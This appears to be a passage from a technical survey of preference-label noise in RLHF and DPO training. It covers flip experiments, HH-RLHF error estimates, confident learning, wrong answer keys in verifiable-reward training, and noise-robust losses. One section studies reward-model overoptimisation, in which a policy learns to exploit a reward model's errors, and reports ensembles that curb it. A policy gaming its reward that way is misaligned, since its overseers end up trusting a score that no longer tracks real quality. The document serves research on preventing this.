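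Stale rollouts also have different remedies. A team can copy the new parameters across more often or lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In tests on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between copies. Many training algorithms also correct for stale rollouts with a ratio of new to old probabilities, much like the one Ackermann and colleagues apply to labels, but that ratio corrects only the policy's update. If the reward model wrongly prefers 400-word answers, the policy will still learn to write them from fresh rollouts, and will learn to do so sooner.

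## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Some researchers keep the answers fixed and swap the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of pairs, whereas the experiments on stale labels kept every label correct and varied the answers. Two studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe the four datasets they tested as "extremely noise invariant". Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that results can be "highly sensitive" to noise.

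### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

The two teams trained different things and measured them differently:

| | Shen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters | A policy with 770 million parameters, trained with DPO |
| Data | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS Arena and SafeRLHF | New pairs of answers to prompts from Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness data |
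| Labels before flipping | Those in the published datasets | Those of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, correct by definition |
| Noise | Random flips | Random flips, or errors concentrated on close pairs |
| Measure | Accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a public test for reward models | How often the policy's answer beats its starting model's, as judged by the same 11-billion-parameter model |

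Shen and colleagues write that flips leave performance unaffected until they reach 30–40% of labels. Their own figures are a little less favourable. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept this share of their peak accuracy:

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
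| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would reach 71% of that peak. A model that kept 95.4% of its peak accuracy would lose about a sixth of its advantage over guessing, and one that kept 78.9% would lose about three quarters.

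In Gao and colleagues' experiment, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points while the noise stayed below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points once it passed 40%. At 45% noise, the policy still beat its starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it did worse than the starting model.

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Both show fairly mild damage with up to about 30% of labels flipped, and much more somewhere around 40%. But neither team measured both reward-model accuracy and policy quality on the same labels, so any explanation of the difference has to rely on comparing two studies with different models and data.

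A newer test suggests that even moderate noise matters for a larger policy. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with and without 20% random flips. They scored it with AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length. The flips lowered the win rate from 32.1% to 25.1% with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and from 35.7% to 27.8% with their own method, GAPO. Both methods lost over a fifth of their win rate, whereas Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures would suggest that this flip rate is nearly harmless. Most of these figures come from single runs, but runs with other random seeds on clean data varied by only about a point.

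### Smaller score gaps and spare labels

One explanation is that randomly flipping fewer than half the labels preserves the ranking but shrinks the score gaps, as the earlier flip formula predicts. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the team added noise.

Smaller gaps affect a policy more than a ranking, because DPO moves the policy away from its starting model in proportion to the fitted gap. A policy trained on smaller gaps therefore changes less and wins less often. Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty to counter noise. It generally didn't help and sometimes made the summaries worse, which makes sense if noise already acts like a stronger penalty.

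The models must also have learned from accidental patterns in the wrong labels, because shrinkage alone can't explain the results. Shrinkage alone would leave accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell in all 16 of Shen and colleagues' combinations of model and dataset. At a flip rate of 50%, it would leave the policy where it started, with a win rate of 50%, but Gao and colleagues' policies did worse than that.

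How much a reward model learns from data with flipped labels depends on how many more labels it has than it needs. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². By this rule, 100,000 labels are worth roughly 36,000 clean ones when 20% are flipped, 16,000 at 30%, and only 4,000 at 40%. This would produce the kind of steepening decline that Gao and colleagues found.

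Flipping 30% of the labels should be about as bad as keeping only 16% of them. Shen and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this, because they also trained on smaller samples of each dataset. Depending on the model, 10–25% of the HH-RLHF labels were enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, while SafeRLHF required at least half. Models trained with 30% flips should therefore have kept around 95% of their accuracy on HH-RLHF and less on SafeRLHF. They kept 85–94% on SafeRLHF, which fits the prediction, but only 79–93% on HH-RLHF, so flipped labels seem to do some harm beyond wasting data. Memorisation is one possible cause. The chat version of Llama 2 may have held up better on HH-RLHF because, as Shen and colleagues mention, part of that dataset had already been used to train it.

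### What counts as noise in the simulated labels

Besides random flips, Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of labeling error that are more common when the two answers are close in quality. In one, the simulated annotator prefers answer A with probability σ((r_A − r_B)/γ), where a larger γ makes the choice more random. In the other, the annotator's estimate of each answer's quality is off by a normally distributed amount. At the same overall noise rate, all three kinds of error did about equal harm.

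The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with every score gap divided by γ. At γ = 1, it describes people who choose each answer with the probability that the 11-billion-parameter model predicts, with no carelessness. The settings that Gao and colleagues list imply that such people would disagree with the model's higher-scored answer on between 20% and 25% of the TL;DR pairs and between 25% and 30% of the Anthropic pairs. Their noise rate therefore includes ordinary differences of opinion, and a team that collects one careful label per pair would probably have a noise rate well above zero.

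The type of error did affect which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues removed pairs with a small gap between the two answers' true scores. Random flips are equally common at every gap size, so this filter couldn't reduce their rate, and it didn't improve the results for that kind of noise. With the other two kinds, it consistently raised the win rate, even though it discarded over half of the pairs. Removing more pairs lowered the win rate because too few remained. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the scores of the model that defined the correct labels. A real team would have to estimate the gaps from noisy labels.

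### Why better calibration can come from worse labels

Shen and colleagues' reward models appeared to improve with noise in one respect, their calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred about 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted predictions into bins, took the difference between the average prediction and the share of answers actually preferred in each bin, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of pairs. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

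The following made-up numbers show how this can happen while the model gets worse:

| Reward model | Probability it gives its favoured answer | How often it is right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 95% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 80% | 72% | 0.08 |
| Always predicts 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last model has perfect calibration and is useless. Shen and colleagues point out themselves that a trivial predictor can reach zero error.

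Noise would harm a reward model that was already well calibrated. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time, a model trained with 30% of labels flipped learns to predict 66%, an error of 0.24. The measured improvement therefore suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and that the flips happened to offset this. Dividing all of its scores by a constant greater than 1 would also have reduced its confidence, without changing any rankings.

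Shen and colleagues also noticed that predictions moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS Arena than for the other datasets, and suggest that HH-RLHF may contain more noise from the start. Another possible reason, from the same paper, is that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback. Similar answers should produce small score gaps even if every label is correct.

### Noise and overoptimisation

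Accuracy on held-out pairs is also weak evidence of what happens when a policy learns to produce the answers a reward model overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and much smaller reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate annotators who disagree about a quarter of the time. That is probably too much noise, because by the earlier conversion, two equally accurate annotators who disagree on 25% of pairs are each wrong on about 15%.

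The team optimised answers with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which is another name for the rejection sampling that Anthropic used. For best-of-n sampling, they used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The researchers used the noisy labels partly because they found overoptimisation hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without them.

Their remedy was an ensemble of five reward models. All five trained on the same labels, but with a different random starting point for the final layer and a different order of examples. The team combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give two answers these scores:

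| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging favours answer A because one model gives it far too high a score, while the other two methods favour answer B. In the experiments with 25% label noise, averaging still led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, but the other two methods prevented it.

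All three methods beat a single reward model in best-of-n sampling. They improved the final true score by about 30% without noise and about 75% with it. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. With 25% noise, the corresponding win rate against single reward models was about 58%.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods completely prevented overoptimisation with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality. The ensembles kept their advantage when the team raised the noise to 35%.

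Validation loss was a poor predictor of which reward models would lead to overoptimisation. Among five trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not lead to it, while others with lower losses did.

Ensembles can only help with errors on which the reward models differ. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, all five models will probably learn the same preference, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal it.

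### Wrong ratings that still favour the right answer

Some datasets record how much better one answer is than another, so a label can be wrong without being completely flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2's seven-level ratings, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns how large a score gap each level represents, whereas Meta assigned each level a fixed margin for Llama 2.

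They corrupted the ratings in two ways. One moved a rating up or down by one level, with equal probability. The other replaced it with any of the seven levels at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Share of ratings corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

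Moving a rating by one level never reverses a preference, so the first column of results is less remarkable than it looks. A rating of +1 becomes 0 or +2, and only a tie can turn into a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues call this a "systematic shift", but the upward and downward moves largely cancel out. An annotator who always rated one kind of answer a level too high would be a harder test.

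Random replacement does reverse preferences, but less often than the percentages suggest. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer, so replacing half of the ratings reverses about 21% of preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% replacement matches the clean baseline. It does on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the error rate rose from 15.7% to 19.6%. That increase could be chance, since the results for one-level moves vary by almost as much without any clear trend. The team didn't test an ordinary two-way reward model under the same noise, so the experiment can't show that graded ratings make training more robust.

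### When the errors favour one kind of answer

Flips that depend on a feature of the answers can reverse what a model learns about that feature. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and consider only what the labels teach about length. Someone then flips 20% of all labels, either at random or only where the longer answer had won:

| Labels | Longer answer wins | Learned score bonus for the longer answer |
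|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | +0.41 |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | +0.24 |
| 20% flipped, all against the longer answer | 40% | −0.41 |

Random flips weaken the true rule, while the one-sided flips reverse it. The 40% figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 0.15 with 100,000. The extra labels only reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimate, which still favors shorter answers.

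Assuming that the flips are random makes this worse. Undoing 20% random flips with the earlier formula would turn the observed 40% into 33%, and the learned bonus into −0.69. A test set with the same bias would also hide the problem, because a rule that always chooses the shorter answer would match 60% of the biased labels but only 40% of the correct ones.

Cho and colleagues flipped labels in Anthropic's data according to length, so that the data favoured shorter answers, and then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on it. At flip rates of 20% or more, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. This fits the idea that a correction for random errors can make results worse when the errors follow a pattern.

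GAPO did best in these tests. It makes a small change to the policy's parameters that lowers the average preference margin in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. It doesn't try to identify wrong labels, and its weights only partly separate them from correct ones. In a test with 20% random flips, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights had 30% of their labels flipped, so most of those pairs were labeled correctly. Its accuracy also fell as length-dependent flips increased, though more gradually than Dr. DPO's. Cho and colleagues varied the flip rate but not the amount of data, so they didn't test directly whether more labels would have helped.

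### Wrong answers in training with verifiable rewards

In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's answers against an answer key, and any errors in the key are the counterpart of label noise. Several studies reported that models could learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. In one, Shao and colleagues trained a model on answers that were supposedly all incorrect, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers.

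Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and a GPT-5 judge to catch matches that the software missed. They then inspected a final random sample of 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors.

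Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the 12,769 problems that remained after the correct answers were removed. Its accuracy on three groups of mathematics tests was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training with random numbers as answers reduced accuracy further, to below the model's starting level.

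Zhu and Kang also object to experiments that flip each reward at random. A program that checks answers against a wrong key makes the same mistake every time the policy attempts that problem, so repeated attempts don't average it out. In their main dataset, the wrong answers also came from the base model, so the policy could earn rewards by repeating its own mistakes.

The percentages of wrong answers in these experiments are not comparable with flip rates. A preference label has only two possible values, so a wrong label cancels a right one, and flipping 50% of labels at random leaves nothing to learn. Wrong answer keys for different mathematics problems have little in common, whereas correct keys all reward sound reasoning. With half of the keys wrong, the best method Zhu and Kang tested scored only a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data. This also suggests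 why it could matter that 16% of the answers in a supposedly worthless dataset were correct.

Real errors had a similar harmful effect in a different task, translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

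Flip experiments on published preference data start with labels that already include errors. If 20% of a dataset's labels were wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of the labels would raise the error rate to 38%, since some of the flips would correct existing errors. Shen and colleagues' figures therefore measure the damage from added noise relative to reward models that the existing noise may already have made worse.

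## How many labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are wrong

Estimates of how many of HH-RLHF's published labels are wrong range from about 25% to 39%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found that about 25% of the labels conflict with the combined scores of ten reward models. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got the same percentage using a single reward model and reversed those labels. Pan and colleagues (2026) flagged 38.97% using the program Cleanlab. The rough conversion described earlier, applied to Anthropic's own agreement figures, gave 25% to 37%.

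The first three studies compared the recorded labels with a model's predictions instead of having people label the pairs again. In at least two of the studies, the model had been trained on the same labels.

### Preference strength by model voting

Wang and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Train ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order. Theirs were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters.
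2. For each pair, take each model's score for the chosen answer and subtract its score for the rejected one.
3. Average the ten gaps. The result is the pair's preference strength.
4. Sort the pairs by preference strength and treat those at the bottom as suspect.

A negative strength means that the models on average score the rejected answer higher, although they trained on a label that favours the chosen one. In one pair, the user asks for a singer's home address. The annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave an address, and the strength is 9.16. In another, the user asks for help with a running routine, and both answers only ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. The strength is 0.0027. A pair about how to study for a test has a strength of −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the recorded choice under the Bradley–Terry formula.

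The 25% figure is the rate at which the averaged models mispredict their own training labels. Any reward model with 75% accuracy gives a quarter of the labels a negative gap, whatever causes its errors. Anthropic's own reward model was slightly less accurate than that, so a 25% error rate is not unusual.

As with the ensembles described earlier, averaging can't remove a bias that all ten models share. If the models learned the Anthropic annotators' preference for answers with broken links, those mistaken labels would have a positive strength and appear correct.

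### Removing, flipping and smoothing the suspect labels

To see how the suspect labels affect a reward model, Wang and colleagues split the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups predicted held-out labels less accurately than chance. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the rest did much better. The top group didn't produce the best model, perhaps because its pairs are so clear-cut that a model can learn them from superficial patterns.

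They then tried three treatments:

- **Removing.** They trained on growing subsets that started with the strongest preferences. As long as the subset left out the suspect pairs, accuracy on held-out labels didn't decline with further training.
- **Flipping.** They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the two lowest groups and trained on those groups again. Accuracy improved.
- **Smoothing.** They replaced a firm label with a less certain one, so that the model aims for a probability of, say, 90% for the chosen answer instead of 100%. This also reduced the harm from the lowest group.

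They also trained policies against the reward models without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training with the original labels, but rose steadily with flipped or smoothed labels. GPT-4 judged answers from the policies with flipped or smoothed labels clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label their validation pairs as an outside check. GPT-4's label matched the recorded one in only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength.

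This is better evidence for the ranking than for the figure of 25%. The validation set held about 17,000 pairs, so the lowest 500 are the bottom 3%. If agreement rises linearly from 16.4% in that group to 54.4% at zero strength, GPT-4 would agree with the recorded label on about a third of the pairs with negative strength. Flipping the labels on all the negative-strength pairs would then, judged by GPT-4's choices, introduce one error for every two it corrected.

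### The same results without any wrong labels

Most of these results could also occur in a dataset with no errors at all. Suppose that the two answers in every pair differ only in length, and that 75% of annotators sincerely prefer the longer one while 25% sincerely prefer the shorter. A reward model that fits these labels gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The tests would then come out like this:

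| Test | Example with no wrong labels | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels with negative strength | 25% | About 25% |
| Held-out accuracy after training only on suspect labels | 25% | Worse than guessing |
| The same after flipping them | 75% | Improved |
| GPT-4's agreement with the lowest labels, if it prefers longer answers | 0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4's agreement with the highest labels | 100% | 95.6% |

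If everybody preferred the longer answer but clicked the wrong button a quarter of the time, every number in the middle column would stay the same. So the tests show that the suspect labels go against the dataset's main pattern, but not why. A model trained only on those labels learns the opposite pattern, so it is bound to do badly on the rest of the dataset, and flipping those labels is bound to help.

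One result partly distinguishes the two explanations. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on both the original human labels of the validation set and GPT-4's labels. On the human labels, the models trained without flipping or smoothing did better. Wang and colleagues say these models were overfitting to noise, but purely random mistakes in the training pairs can't help a model predict random mistakes in other pairs. In the example above, flipping leaves the accuracy on held-out labels at 75%, because the model predicts "longer" either way.

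A drop in accuracy suggests that flipping removed something systematic about how annotators choose. This could be a bad habit they share, or a reasonable preference that applies only to some prompts, such as a preference for short answers to quick questions. HH-RLHF also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so a refusal can rightly win in one part and lose in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of conflict caused the smaller gains on helpfulness.

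### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Xu and colleagues took the direct route. They needed reliable labels for testing a method that spends human effort on selected pairs, so they trained one reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label to which it gave a negative gap. That was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons. They then trained policies of 3 billion parameters with DPO on both versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of the supervised model they had started from:

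| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The choice of prompts could easily explain the difference on TL;DR but not the one on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of the 4.7-point difference on HH-RLHF could still come from random variation between training runs.

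The paper concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. That puts the error rate in HH-RLHF above 12.5%, but doesn't show that it is as high as 25%.

Flipping could also have helped by acting much like a weaker KL penalty. In the example with long and short answers, it makes the labels unanimous, so the score gap that fits them grows from 1.10 without limit. Xu and colleagues used one penalty setting for HH-RLHF. They could have separated the two effects by training on the original labels with a weaker penalty and checking whether the win rate rose just as much.

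Another possible explanation is that the flipped labels are closer to what a language model judge would choose. One of their other results counts against this, because a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same dataset won only 49.2% of comparisons, slightly less than one trained on the original human labels.

They then used the flipped labels as the correct answers in all their other experiments, including the baseline they call "Human", where a quarter of the labels are the opposite of what a person chose. The flips also help explain why one of their reward models could match 91.8% of the HH-RLHF test labels, because flipping replaced many of the judgments that are hard for a reward model to predict.

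### Cleanlab and confident learning

Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a classifier on all parts but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each possible label, average the predicted probability of that label over the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
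3. Flag an item if the predicted probability of some other label reaches that label's threshold.

Suppose the items labelled "good" have an average predicted probability of 0.9 for "good". The method flags an item labelled "bad" if the classifier gives it a 0.95 chance of being good, but not if the chance is 0.7. Using each label's average as its threshold adjusts for a classifier that is generally too confident or too cautious.

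Leaving out each item's own label prevents the classifier from memorising it, which is an advantage over Wang and colleagues' procedure. But the classifier still learns the majority's habits from the other labels. A flag means only that the classifier would have predicted a different label, which doesn't establish that the annotator made a mistake.

A high rate can also mean that the classifier is poor. If it has learned nothing, its predictions scatter around 0.5 regardless of the label, both thresholds are about 0.5, and about half of all items end up on the wrong side. Pan and colleagues reported the following rates, listed here with the kind of judgment behind each label:

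| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% | Severity of harm in an answer |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% | Rating of one answer |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% | Rating of one answer, by an AI model |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% | Choice between two answers |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% | Preference between two answers, taken from Reddit votes |

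SHP's rate is close to what random guessing would produce. That could mean the labels are almost random, or that this classifier couldn't predict them. Pan and colleagues don't say which classifier they used.

The low rates all come from ratings of single answers and the high rates from comparisons, and this difference may explain more of the gap than carelessness does. HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000 pairs. Pan and colleagues' figure of 321,600 is almost exactly twice that, so they seem to have split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one and classified them separately.

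If they did, many flags would be unavoidable. The two replies to the runner are nearly interchangeable, but one would be labeled "good" and the other "bad". A classifier that scores each reply separately would give both about the same probability, so it would tend to disagree with one of the labels. The method would also flag a poor answer that an annotator rightly preferred to a worse one. The 38.97% would then be a share of answers rather than comparisons, so it and the 25% wouldn't measure the same thing.

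A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. Pan and colleagues treat HelpSteer as reliable enough to use as ground truth in their experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

### Confident models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues could observe disagreement directly because their two datasets have at least three labels per pair. They traced most of it to underspecified prompts and matters of style. They also tested whether reward models can identify the pairs people disagree about, which is directly relevant to preference strength.

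If they can, disputed pairs should usually have smaller score gaps than pairs on which annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly compared one pair of each kind and measured how often the disputed pair had the smaller gap. For their Bradley–Terry models, it did 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help. For two much larger public reward models, the figures were 49% and 40%.

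A large score gap is therefore poor evidence that people would agree. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 over the two necklace answers, and a reward model scores the long one 3 points higher. A label from one of the 40% would have a strength of −3 and look like an obvious mistake. Averaging ten models wouldn't change this if they were all overconfident about the same pair.

Checking against a language model has a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner about as often in pairs that annotators disagreed on (73.8%) as in pairs with a clear preference (73.1%). In a test using prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where annotators disagreed over whether the model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When GPT-4 disagrees with a label in HH-RLHF, the label may be wrong, or the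 pair may be one that annotators would also disagree on.

Models can learn to recognise disputed pairs to some extent if each pair has several labels. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of opinions for each answer instead of a single score. The best versions ranked disputed pairs correctly 58% to 65% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding which labels to flip.

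This evidence doesn't show that most of HH-RLHF's suspect labels are matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues studied other datasets, and Anthropic vetted its annotators only lightly, so carelessness could be more common in its data. Sorting disagreements by cause also takes judgment. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 pairs, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.58 for the two datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

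Later work doesn't always treat disagreement as information. Two years after Zhang and colleagues first published, Pan and colleagues listed subjective bias among the causes of noise. Their training method leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar answers. They acknowledge that this could fail if wrong labels follow a systematic pattern. It could also remove correct labels from people with unusual but consistent preferences.

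### What independent relabelling would have to show

New human labels could distinguish between these explanations if several people judged each pair without seeing the original label or any model's score. One new label per pair wouldn't be enough, because if half of the new labels on suspect pairs matched the old ones, all the pairs might be near-ties, or half of the old labels might be plainly wrong and the rest plainly right.

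With five new annotators per pair, the explanations predict different results:

| Why the label looks suspect | Chance that a new annotator picks the recorded answer | Chance that all five pick the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first annotator made a plain mistake | 5% | 77% |
| The first annotator held a minority view | 30% | 17% |
| The answers are about equally good | 50% | 3% |

The percentages in the middle column are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. If most of the quarter of pairs with negative preference strength are mislabeled, new annotators should unanimously reject the recorded answer on most of those pairs. If the annotators are usually split, flipping the labels mainly erases minority views and turns near-ties into firm preferences.

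The sample also has to include pairs with high strength, because a model trained on the annotators' labels won't flag a mistake that most of them share. New annotators might repeat such mistakes, so someone has to open the links and check the facts. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would measure an error rate of 25% to within about 3 percentage points.

Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" meant, so a new annotator with a different idea of helpfulness doesn't prove the original label wrong. Relabelling under a detailed policy would produce a higher error rate, but part of it would come from differences between that policy and Anthropic's original instructions.

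Relabelling could also test whether flipping labels with a reward model works well enough in practice. A team could train one policy on the original labels, one on labels flipped by a reward model, and one on labels changed only where new annotators nearly all agreed, and then have people compare the policies' answers. If the second policy did as well as the third, including on prompts where people's tastes differ, there would be little reason to prefer the more expensive human relabelling.

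## Training losses that correct for flipped labels

A team can change the training loss to allow for some labels being wrong, instead of relabelling the data. The simplest corrections assume one flip rate for the whole dataset, and more elaborate ones estimate during training which labels are likely to be wrong.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

DPO gives each labelled pair a score gap

z = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

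where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Write w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one. The ordinary loss is L(w,l) = −log σ(z). With the opposite label, it would be L(l,w) = −log σ(−z).

Two corrections combine these losses, using a flip rate ε that the team has to supply:

- Label smoothing minimises (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w). Chowdhury and colleagues trace its use with DPO to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. Wang and colleagues used the same formula to smooth suspect labels in HH-RLHF.
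- Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, minimises [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The minus sign in robust DPO makes the loss unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To prove this, let a be the ordinary loss for the correct label and b the loss for the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it is flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. The average numerator is

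(1 − ε)²a − ε(1 − ε)b + ε(1 − ε)b − ε²a = (1 − 2ε)a

and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a.

Suppose that ε = 0.2 and the policy gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred:

| Loss | Label correct (80% of the time) | Label flipped (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 |
| Smoothed | 0.545 | 1.863 | 0.808 |
| Robust | −0.627 | 3.035 | 0.105 |

The robust loss averages 0.105, which matches the proof. The smoothed loss on a correct label is 0.545, the same as the average ordinary loss with 20% flips, because smoothing a label has the same average effect as flipping it at rate ε. Smoothing labels that already include 20% flips therefore has the same average effect as raising the flip rate to 32%.

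### Averaging and memorising

If everybody prefers answer A and every label is correct, ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap z, because its loss approaches zero but never reaches it. The smoothed loss has slope σ(z) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the gap stops growing at ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

If 20% of the labels are flipped and the policy averages over many similar pairs, ordinary DPO already stops at a score gap of ln 4 = 1.39. Smoothing then reduces the gap to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, worsening the shrinkage. Smoothing helps when a policy memorises individual labels, because it limits how far a single wrong label can push the scores.

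Robust DPO recovers the true gap when the policy averages over noisy labels, but its loss has no lower bound when the policy memorises them. For a large gap z, the loss on a recorded label is about −εz/(1 − 2ε), or −z/3 at a flip rate of ε = 0.2. A policy that can fit every label separately, including the wrong ones, can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps. Ordinary DPO's gradient fades once a pair fits well, but at ε = 0.2 the size of robust DPO's gradient with respect to z never drops below one third.

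Label flips give the robust loss a variance of ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². In the worked example, the standard deviation is 1.5 at a flip rate of 20%, 5.4 at 40% and 10.9 at 45%, while the average to be estimated remains 0.105. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But the average shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation, so the noise is just as large relative to the signal.

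Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, retrained several losses under the same conditions with 30% random flips. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training from preferences, and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. A GPT model judged the answers, with these win rates:

| Loss | AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen3 4B | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% | 56.8% |
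| Smoothed | 60.5% | 46.9% | 61.8% |
| Robust | 62.1% | 50.4% | 62.6% |
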